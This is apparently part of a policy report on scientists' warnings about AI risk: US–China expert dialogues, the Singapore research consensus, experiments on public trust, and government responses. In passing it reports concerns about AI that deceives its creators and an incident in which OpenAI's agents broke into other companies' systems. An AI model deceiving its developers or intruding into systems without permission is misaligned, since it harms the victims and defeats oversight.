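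For example, by 1962 the American and Soviet governments were stuck on how to detect secret underground nuclear tests, because the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil and the Soviets feared spies. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed "black boxes", sealed automatic instruments that would record tremors without anyone visiting. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Kennedy three such stations. The proposal very probably influenced his offer, since the idea was unusual and he took it up within about three months. But the two sides still could not agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

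Missile defence is a less clear case. American scientists argued at Pugwash in the 1960s that defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues found it odd to object to a defensive weapon, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still held that view in 1967. Five years later his government signed a treaty limiting such systems. Evangelista gives the scientists' conversations some of the credit, but the Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. Their own system around Moscow was not very effective, and the Americans had begun building one.

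Participants also had to worry about suspicion at home. In 1961 the staff of the Senate subcommittee that had summoned Pauling published a report treating Pugwash as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. The historian Paul Rubinson has described how anticommunism affected the American participants. Soviet scientists could attend only with official approval and tended to defend their government's position in the formal sessions.

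### Trust at home

Émile Zola had authority because he wanted nothing from ministers, but a scientist in a track-two dialogue needs access to them. A Chinese computer scientist whom nobody in Beijing trusted might speak more freely at a dialogue in Venice, but could do little with the result. In Sapiro's terms, these scientists combine two roles, the independent specialist and the expert whom leaders consult.

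Hinton's signature on the extinction statement showed that an expert was worried, but when he and Andrew Yao sign the same statement, they also show that experts on both sides of a political divide share a worry and can agree on how to word it. Opponents of regulation in the United States often say that China would not follow any American restraint. The Dialogues show that well-connected Chinese scientists favour limits, which is a partial answer to that argument, but it is unclear whether the Chinese government would accept those limits.

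The Dialogues seem to have better access to government on the Chinese side. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that the leaders of China's AI safety institute include Yao, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. All three have signed statements from the Dialogues. Participants also met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and the best-known Western signatories, Bengio and Hinton, live in Canada.

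Some participants have tried to reach American politicians in public. In April 2026 Xue spoke alongside Max Tegmark, who signed the Oxford statement, at an event that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill (I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Sanders opposes President Trump, so the event probably did little to persuade the officials who deal with Beijing, and it may have made the cause look partisan to some of them.

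### A small group that already agreed

People who thought AI was harmless would be unlikely to be invited to these dialogues or to attend. Bengio and Russell had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement before the Ditchley Park meeting, and MIRI records that Zeng had signed both as well. Campaigners should therefore not cite a "consensus statement" from such a group as evidence of what Chinese or Western researchers in general believe.

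A joint statement by people who already fear AI is useful even though it isn't a survey of scientists' views, because the signatories may still disagree about open models, inspections or which country should go first. Pugwash also began with people who already feared nuclear war. But the American and Soviet scientists there disagreed for years about missile defence, and the talks were valuable because the Soviet side changed its mind. The published statements from the AI meetings do not record who changed position on what, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything similar has happened.

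Readers may doubt the independence of both groups. Tsinghua is a public university, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, is a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Readers cannot know whether such people would sign a text that their government disliked. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Beijing statement and an Anthropic researcher signed the Venice one, although Gardels describes the participants as "disinterested scientists".

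Some evidence suggests that the Chinese signatories believe the statements they sign. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and Yao warned publicly in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. If they speak only with official permission, their signatures are weaker evidence of their beliefs but better evidence of what the Chinese government will tolerate, which an American negotiator might find more useful.

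Futurism criticised the Venice statement as vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. That criticism is fair for the Venice statement, but the earlier red lines from Beijing were more specific, and in London the signatories described attacks on hospitals, water supplies and financial markets.

The complaint that the statements change nothing is harder to answer. In 2024 the signatories wanted to prohibit AI that deceives its creators or conducts cyberattacks. By the signatories' own account in Shanghai and London, developers have since built systems that can do something close to both, and no government has shut them down.

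Defenders can point to less visible benefits. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the last official American–Chinese talks on AI to May 2024. Scientists from the two countries kept meeting until the governments agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the 2024 talks stalled and recommend that new delegations combine senior officials with technical experts. The Dialogues have produced a few dozen experts who already know their counterparts, but these experts are useful only if someone appoints them or asks their advice.

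In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that official talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but it also gives a suspicious official in Beijing reason to think that such conversations, including the scientists' private ones, are a way of gathering intelligence. A participant known to have brought back useful information would be less trusted abroad, though more trusted at home.

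### Agreeing on research first

Singapore has tried a less demanding route. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from China, the West and elsewhere to agree on which problems in AI safety most needed work. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025). After a second meeting in May 2026, the organisers published a new edition in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and from several governments' safety institutes.

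These meetings are less private than the Dialogues because the Singapore government hosts them and supplies four of the seven secretariat members. Contributors still speak for themselves and not for their employers. Seven of the 14 members of the meetings' 2026 steering committee, including Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Xue, have also signed statements from the Dialogues.

Companies sell made-to-order genetic material, which a terrorist could use to build a virus, and screening the orders is one defence. The scientists in London called for comprehensive, compulsory screening as an immediate priority, while the Singapore document lists screening among research directions that experts judge urgent. Governments would have to pass or change a law to follow the London text but only fund research to follow the Singapore one, which helps to explain why so many companies and public bodies contributed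 to the Singapore document.

According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the Consensus is "not a policy document", and agreeing on research benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. But the 2026 edition moves somewhat closer to policy. It sorts the research by policy area, and its companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires. The contributors also added a fourth main area of research, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

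They also concede that existing safety methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. This seriously limits what the whole approach can achieve. If developers are not using the methods they already have, a better list of research topics will do little to prevent such incidents, and somebody has to ask for the rules that the London signatories wanted.

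The Consensus is probably better than the Dialogues for the credibility of AI safety as a research field. It lists open problems, and other scientists can judge whether these are interesting without having to support a treaty. The Dialogues give policymakers more to act on, but they also contain more that other researchers could object to.

### Resemblance and influence

Ya-Qin Zhang has made the boldest claim about the Dialogues' influence. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him as saying that many governments, "including China", had used the statements in forming policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but he helped convene the Dialogues, and he named no policy or regulation.

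Some official Chinese language resembles the scientists' proposals. In Venice the scientists asked for incident reporting, contingency plans and early-warning thresholds. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, and for measures to prevent loss of control over AI. A reader of only these two texts might conclude that Xi's speechwriters had borrowed from the scientists.

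MIRI, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, has collected earlier Chinese statements that make it doubtful that Beijing took its wording from the scientists. In July 2023, three months before the first Dialogue, China's ambassador to the UN had already called for risk warning and response mechanisms, and said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The scientists may have adopted words that they knew Beijing would accept, or both may have taken them from the general language of disaster planning. The scientists' statements could still have helped to keep Beijing's attention on the subject, but the similar wording does not show that they did.

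A closer match came in September 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Washington. The two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the leaders' next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

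The Venice signatories had proposed both incident reporting and testing. But OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems two months before the summit, which gave both governments a new reason to want a warning channel. The two countries were also working on crisis communications between their armed forces, and an AI channel is an obvious extension of that work. MacCarthy and Schonander had publicly recommended a modest exchange of technical practices in July. With so many possible sources, we cannot conclude from the resemblance that the Dialogues were the decisive one.

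The governments also took up only the easier proposals. Compulsory safety cases and independent audits would restrict AI development, but an emergency phone line does not. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Better evidence would be an official's recollection of taking an idea from a meeting, a draft with a participant's comments, or a government offer containing a proposal as distinctive as the black boxes. The demand that a third of research budgets go to safety is distinctive enough, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted it. Much of the evidence about Pugwash became available only decades later, when participants talked and Soviet archives opened, so the lack of proof after three years does not count heavily against the Dialogues.

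## What do experiments and surveys show about public trust?

In experiments, climate scientists who publicly support a policy usually lose little or no trust. They lose more if police arrest them at a protest. The journal *Nature* lost a great deal of trust among Donald Trump's supporters when they learned that it had endorsed his opponent. There is less evidence on AI. Americans rate AI scientists as less trustworthy than scientists in general, but the survey that found this did not include AI scientists until 2024, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, so it has no ratings from before those warnings.

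Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Researchers write several versions of a short text about a scientist, varying what the scientist does in public, and randomly assign each participant one version to read. Participants then rate how much they trust the scientist. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' ratings is very probably due to the change in the text. Researchers often report this difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

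### Supporting a policy

In the best-known of these experiments, published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 people Facebook posts by a fictional meteorologist, David Wilson. The mildest of the six versions reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. Stronger ones recommended particular policies, such as limiting emissions from coal-fired power plants or building more nuclear plants. Participants then rated both Wilson and scientists as a whole.

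The ratings hardly differed, according to the earth science magazine Eos. Wilson lost credibility only when he recommended nuclear power, and only slightly. Asking for limits on coal plants, an equally political demand, did not hurt his credibility. Kotcher's team concluded that people may react more to the policy a scientist supports than to the advocacy itself.

Scientists who want to speak out could read too much into this result. The team chose a meteorologist because people tend to trust weather forecasters, and a Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy. Each version had about 200 readers, so a comparison of any two posts might not detect a loss of credibility smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

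*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes, in a review of earlier work, another experiment in which the kind of policy mattered. Climate scientists who wrote newspaper articles suggesting education campaigns were seen as more credible than those who only gave information, but those who recommended regulation and compulsory measures were not.

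Scientists can seem partisan even when they warn about a risk without proposing solutions. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2015 experiment in which 808 Americans read part of a newspaper article. In it, a fictional scientist warned about flu, severe weather, climate change or marijuana but offered no solutions. Warnings about the two controversial subjects, climate change and marijuana, sometimes changed readers' view of the scientist's politics, which in turn affected how credible they found the scientist. Liberals revised their view of the scientist's politics most when the warning was about marijuana, a danger that worries American conservatives more than liberals.

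All these experiments concern one scientist speaking alone. The closest climate parallel to an open letter is *How scientists’ collective climate advocacy affects public trust in scientists* (Giles, 2024). Other researchers cite it among the studies that found no loss of credibility.

Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). In most countries, a majority agreed that scientists should engage more in policymaking. Americans are more divided. In one survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 51 per cent thought that scientists should take an active role in policy debates. 67 per cent of Democrats agreed, but only 35 per cent of Republicans did. People who welcome scientists' advice in general may still object when it goes against them, so these surveys cannot replace the experiments.

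### Protest and arrest

In October 2024, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling (*Out of the labs and into the streets*, 2025). The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In one version of each article, only ordinary citizens took part. In the other two, an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, either endorsed the protest or joined it.

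Readers trusted environmental scientists as a group about equally, whichever version of the article they read. Their answers were 38 times more likely if Fraser's behaviour had no effect on this trust than if it had one, which is strong evidence of no effect. The evidence about Fraser personally was much weaker, at less than two to one. It also came only from comparing endorsement with participation, because the citizens-only article did not mention Fraser. Fraser took a side in both of the other versions, so the experiment cannot show how taking a side affects a scientist's own credibility.

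Fraser's support for the protest also did not make readers more opposed to drilling or more willing to give money to environmental groups. Many may hardly have noticed it. When participants described the article in their own words, only 29 per cent of those who had read about Fraser mentioned a scientist endorsing or joining the protest.

In their first study, Thürmer and colleagues had 491 Americans read about an activist scientist, who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another scientist, who gave public lectures and interviews. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They also thought the activist was slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists' messages about equally.

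The second study, in September 2025, had 636 participants and described a more disruptive activist, whom police had arrested for helping to block a railway. The other scientist taught classes and organised lectures. This time the gap in perceived expertise was 0.63 standard deviations. Participants' confidence in the scientist's findings was 6.71 out of 10 for the activist and 8.15 for the teacher. Thürmer and colleagues describe the negative effects of activism as "small but reliable", which fits the first study's results better than the second's.

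The arrest also reduced trust in scientists who had not protested. Participants trusted other scientists in the activist's area of research 0.25 standard deviations less than those in the teacher's area. This is the result that matters most for AI safety, where a few famous people sign letters and many others share the consequences. The loss of trust was greatest among people who already had little trust in science, and smaller among those on the political left. Participants who called themselves activists trusted the two research areas almost equally.

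But the profiles differed in more than whether the scientist protested. In the first study, the activist wrote of seeing no strong divide between research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Some readers may have objected to the activist's statement more than to the rallies. Each participant also read both profiles, which invites a comparison people seldom make in everyday life. That comparison may explain why Thürmer and colleagues found a loss for the whole research area and Dablander and colleagues, whose participants read only one article, did not. Even the arrested scientist's ratings stayed well above the middle of the scale.

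Real protests can also split opinion without changing the average much. Researchers surveyed Americans just before and just after the 2017 March for Science rallies and found that liberals' opinions of scientists had improved while conservatives' had worsened.

Some results even point the other way, judging by the title of a conference abstract by van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*. Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* and concluded that the effects depend on the speaker, the audience, the form of advocacy and the political setting. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, they found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines scientists' credibility. Dablander and Sachisthal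 helped write this review, so it is not an independent check on their experiment.

### Endorsing a candidate

Before the 2020 American presidential election, *Nature* published an editorial supporting Joe Biden. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half received a summary of the editorial, and the other half read about the journal's new page design.

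Reading about the endorsement greatly reduced Trump supporters' confidence in *Nature*, by 0.85 standard deviations for how well informed it was and 0.63 for its impartiality. Biden supporters' confidence rose by only 0.11 and 0.05 on the same measures. There was also little sign that reading about the editorial changed anyone's opinion of either candidate, which was its main purpose.

Zhang then offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19, from a choice of sources. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had read about the page design asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. They were turning down information that might have protected their health, so they were probably not just expressing annoyance in a survey. Reading about the endorsement also lowered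 Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

Before participants read the text, Zhang asked them how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, the loss of trust was two to three times as large for those who had thought it very unlikely as for those who were sure it had happened. Trump supporters seem to have lost trust because they learned something about the journal, since a mere reminder of politics should have affected both groups equally. If the same is true of open letters, a scientist's first letter would reduce trust more than the tenth, because by then the audience already knows the scientist's views. The view that scientists use up some of their authority each time they speak out doesn't predict this, but Zhang's participants answered in a single session, so the experiment can't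 settle which view is right.

Zhang's experiment also can't show how much trust *Nature* actually lost. Zhang showed the endorsement to people who might never have heard of it otherwise, and did not ask them again later. Unlike most individual professors, *Nature* is famous enough to represent science as a whole.

### Where an AI letter fits

Scientists ask different things of an audience in each of these forms of politics. A scientist who advocates a policy wants people to accept it, which they can do without caring who else supports it. Scientists who engage in activism, such as marching, campaigning or civil disobedience, also show that they belong to a movement, which people may dislike even if they share its aims. A scientist who endorses a candidate is asking people for their vote, and anyone who supports the other candidate learns that the scientist is an opponent.

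The losses of trust roughly increase in this order, though the studies used different scales and comparisons. The nuclear plant case shows that what is said matters as well as how it is said.

The extinction statement is relatively mild. It recommends no measure, so it most closely resembles the warnings in Vraga and colleagues' experiment. The pause letter, which called for a government moratorium, and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence are more like the articles recommending regulation, which gained their authors no extra credibility.

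Both letters are also partly activism. Thürmer and colleagues list petitioning alongside marching and civil disobedience, and an organisation that gathers thousands of signatures is certainly campaigning. But a professor who signs an online form disrupts nobody, and people who read about the letter in the news may not think of the signatories as activists. None of the AI letters in this report endorsed a candidate. The *Nature* experiment is therefore weak evidence of how they have affected trust so far, though it is a fair guide to what could happen if one party adopted the signatories' cause.

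Judging only by the climate experiments, the average American's trust in a scientist who signed an AI letter would probably fall by no more than the 0.15 standard deviations that Thürmer and colleagues found for ordinary activism, and might not fall at all. People who dislike regulation might react more strongly. This inference could be wrong for two reasons. The climate scientists in the experiments were invented, while many people have an opinion of Geoffrey Hinton or Elon Musk before they read what they have signed. Many of the AI signatories also helped to build the technology, and some still do, whereas climate scientists warn mostly about other people's products. Readers may therefore take an AI warning as an admission or dismiss the signatory as a hypocrite. Hypocrisy was one of the two charges that activism made more believable in both of Thürmer and colleagues' studies, even though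 those activists had not worked for an oil company.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked American adults to judge AI scientists in February 2024 and again in February 2025, with more than 1,500 respondents each time. They used the same questions for scientists in general and, in November 2023, for climate scientists. Answers ran from 1 to 5, with higher numbers always more favourable.

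| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |

Respondents rated AI scientists below other scientists, and the gap was about twice as large for trustworthiness and values as for competence. AI scientists scored lowest on avoiding unintended consequences. Many Americans apparently think AI scientists are competent but doubt that the results of their work will be good.

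The survey cannot show whether the open letters caused the low ratings, because Walter and colleagues first asked about AI scientists 11 months after the pause letter. They had no earlier rating to compare with the 2.9 for trustworthiness. If the rating was 3.5 in early 2023, something reduced it sharply within a year, but if it was already 2.9, the letters did no visible damage. Even an earlier rating would not have separated the effect of the letters from that of other events. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was also spreading during that year, and people were reading about its mistakes and worrying about their jobs.

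The second survey found almost no change in the rating for trustworthiness, which went from 2.99 in February 2024 to 2.97 in February 2025. Prominent scientists continued to warn about AI throughout that year, and the first full International AI Safety Report came out near the end of it. These later warnings do not seem to have reduced trust much further, though something else could have offset a loss.

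The phrase "AI scientists" is also ambiguous. Respondents may have thought of an engineer at OpenAI, a chief executive who appears on television, or Yoshua Bengio. The survey did not ask separately about safety researchers, who are far outnumbered by the people who build AI systems. In a separate poll in five countries, 42 per cent of respondents did not believe that AI developers had the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent believed that they did.

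A low rating could even mean that the warnings persuaded people. Someone whom Hinton had convinced that AI might escape human control would have good reason to say that AI scientists cause unintended consequences, and might trust Hinton more for saying so. The survey would record this as a worse opinion of AI scientists. To measure how the letters affected the credibility of safety research, pollsters would have to ask about people who warn of AI's risks separately from people who build AI.

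The political results are more encouraging for the signatories, because opinions of AI scientists varied little with ideology. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, averaged over the survey's 13 questions. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Political ideology explained only 2 per cent of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, compared with 31 per cent for climate scientists. It also did not predict support for federal funding of AI research, though it did predict support for funding other science.

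In early 2025, then, a warning about AI did not automatically mark a scientist as left-wing or right-wing, the way a warning about climate change might. This is partly why Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could later support the same statement on superintelligence. But scientists can lose this advantage. Since then, the president's adviser David Sacks has attacked the companies' proposals as regulatory capture, and Bernie Sanders has invited scientists to warn about AI on Capitol Hill. These ratings are nearly two years old, so they cannot show whether the disputes have made opinion more partisan.

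### What headlines about extinction do

Critics of the extinction statement said it would distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. Of the participants, 1,500 lived in Britain and the rest lived in the United States.

They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening sentences in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

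The extinction headlines worked in the sense that readers thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points out of 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on opinions of present harms was mixed:

- In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. The third experiment found a smaller rise, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run.
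- In the second experiment, the same headlines made present harms seem less serious, by 0.42 points out of 10. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the same correction.
- In the third and largest experiment, that fall did not reappear, and the estimate was slightly positive.

Readers in every group of the third experiment also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, including those who had just read about extinction. The paper's title is a little stronger than these results support, since one experiment came close to finding a distraction effect. Still, a strong and consistent effect would probably have shown up among so many people.

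The critics also worried about how reporters and legislators divide their attention, which the experiments do not measure. A participant can rate both extinction and fraud as serious risks, but reporters and legislators have limited time to spend on them.

Hoes and Gilardi's results also provide little evidence about the credibility of scientists. The researchers varied the headlines people read about AI but did not test whether it mattered who had issued the warning. None of the 19 outcomes they measured was trust in scientists.

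### Agreeing with a warning and acting on it

When asked, many people agree that AI could be dangerous. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute put the exact wording of the extinction statement to 1,001 American voters, and 70 per cent agreed. When Harvard's undergraduate association asked 273 students in 2024, only about 40 per cent did. But agreeing was easy, because respondents did not have to choose between AI and the other risks in the statement, pandemics and nuclear war.

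*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) set out to find which short messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

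Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the extinction statement, despite its press coverage.

The method only ranks the themes by preference, so existential risk's last place doesn't show whether its messages moved many people or none. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and an unusually good message about extinction might have raised the average for existential risk.

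Trippenbach and colleagues suggest psychological reasons for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about events unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not examine them. Respondents may simply have thought extinction unlikely or doubted that a petition could prevent it.

The researchers all worked for campaigning or policy organisations and wanted to know how to mobilise the public. They recommend talking about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce the more extreme risks. This may be good campaigning, but it could be risky for a scientist who fears extinction and talks about unemployment because it tests better, since they will seem less candid if the reason comes out. The message test could not detect this effect because it measured how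 appealing the messages were, not how much people trusted whoever sent them.

A live audience with more time can respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a March 2026 event at Harvard where Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk and then answered a moderator's objections and audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

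Most people's answers did not change after the talk, but a third gave a higher estimate and 7 per cent a lower one. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The numbers are small, but such a talk seems to have the most influence on people who have not heard the argument before.

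The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and 93 per cent already agreed with the extinction statement before the talk began. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Soares also co-wrote the study with the moderator, Greg Kestin. They asked respondents about the risk and how confident they were in their own estimates, but not whether they trusted Soares more or less after the talk. He probably gained some credibility with those who changed their minds, and may have lost some with the two experts.

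### An experiment on the signatories

None of these studies tests whether signing a letter about AI changes people's trust in the person who signed it. Researchers could test it with the methods that Zhang and Thürmer and colleagues used. They would describe a computer scientist with the same prizes and publications to everyone, and vary only the public behaviour:

- The scientist publishes research on AI safety and makes no public statements.
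- The scientist explains the risks in lectures and interviews but recommends nothing.
- The scientist signs the extinction statement.
- The scientist signs a letter demanding a halt to the most advanced AI development.
- The scientist signs the same letter while working for an AI company.

The experiment needs the version with no public statements to avoid the gap in the climate protest experiment. Each participant should read only one version, to avoid the side-by-side comparison in Thürmer and colleagues' studies. Participants would then rate the competence and honesty of the scientist and of a second AI safety researcher who had signed nothing. The second rating would show whether a letter helps or harms colleagues who did not sign it. Participants could also choose between reports by different researchers, as Zhang's participants chose between articles, so the experiment would measure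 behaviour as well as opinions.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers usually need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² people in each. For a difference of 0.15, that is about 700 people per version, or 3,500 in all. Testing whether Republicans and Democrats react differently would take about four times as many people, if their reactions also differed by 0.15. To test the effect of famous signatories, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that Hinton had signed a particular letter, which is true and which many of them would not know.

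Measuring credibility with other researchers requires a separate experiment. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with colleagues, because only colleagues can judge whether a scientist's methods are sound. AI researchers could review a short paper or grant proposal after reading a note about its author. Only half of the notes would mention that the author had signed one of the letters. If reviewers gave the same work lower scores when the note mentioned the signature, young researchers would have good reason to hesitate before signing.

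A survey experiment of this kind records a first impression, and a warning may look wiser or more foolish a year later. Researchers could question the same people again after some months and remind half of them of a relevant event, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, to see whether people give credit to scientists who had warned of something similar. The organisers of the next open letter will know its publication date in advance, so they could easily pay an independent polling company to ask about AI safety researchers the week before, the week after, and a year later.

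## Did governments act on the warnings, and did repetition weaken them?

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in speeches in 2023. Each then announced or proposed a new body to study AI. Governments mostly responded to that year's warnings by funding research and testing, and few put binding limits on companies. Officials did less in response to the 2025 calls, which were more demanding. Repetition is one possible reason, but the American government had also changed in between.

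### What officials did in 2023

A government may act after a warning for other reasons. In the table, "explicit" means that officials cited a warning as a reason for acting. "Timing only" means that they acted soon after a warning without citing it as a reason. "None" means that they had started earlier or pointed to an older policy.

| Response | Date | Link to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| White House reply to the pause letter | March 2023 | None |
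| Promise by 12 members of the European Parliament to regulate powerful general models | April 2023 | Explicit |
| Britain's £100 million AI taskforce | April 2023 | Timing only |
| US Senate hearing on rules for AI | May 2023 | Timing only |
| Von der Leyen's proposal for a global scientific panel | September 2023 | Explicit |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | October 2023 | Explicit |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Timing only |
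| Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU | November 2023 | Timing only |
| American AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Timing only |
| The EU's AI Act as a whole | Proposed 2021, adopted 2024 | None |

Britain is the clearest case of a government acting on the warnings. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the extinction statement and said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, it was up to leaders to take them seriously "and to act". He then announced the institute and promoted the summit at Bletchley Park and an expert panel modelled on the climate panel. He said he was acting because developers were worried about their own technology, and he emphasized the companies over the professors who had also signed.

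In the same speech, Sunak told people not to lose sleep over the risk and noted that some experts think it will never happen. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand. The statement's signatories had proposed no specific measures, so he could follow it without restricting anyone.

The money also came before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot explain the budget. The government announced its taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million to develop AI foundation models, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*. By October Sunak was describing that £100 million as the largest safety budget of any country, a change of purpose that the warnings may explain.

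Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May 2023. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME (*Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025) that he had asked the three why they had signed a declaration ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety did not publish the statement until 30 May. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers were already collecting signatures, or the two sources may have conflated separate conversations more than a year later. The UK government's own note of the meeting lists "existential threats" among the subjects discussed, so the idea had reached the prime minister before the statement was published.

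At that meeting the three executives agreed to let the government test their models before release. British officials then asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request and later conceded in private that it had been a mistake. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. TIME noted that the institute often kept its results secret and had not yet shown that its tests made any system safer.

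Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was also pressing other countries to agree with him that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both signed, refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not mention the scientists' letters, but Sunak had quoted one of them six days earlier.

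### Europe and the United States

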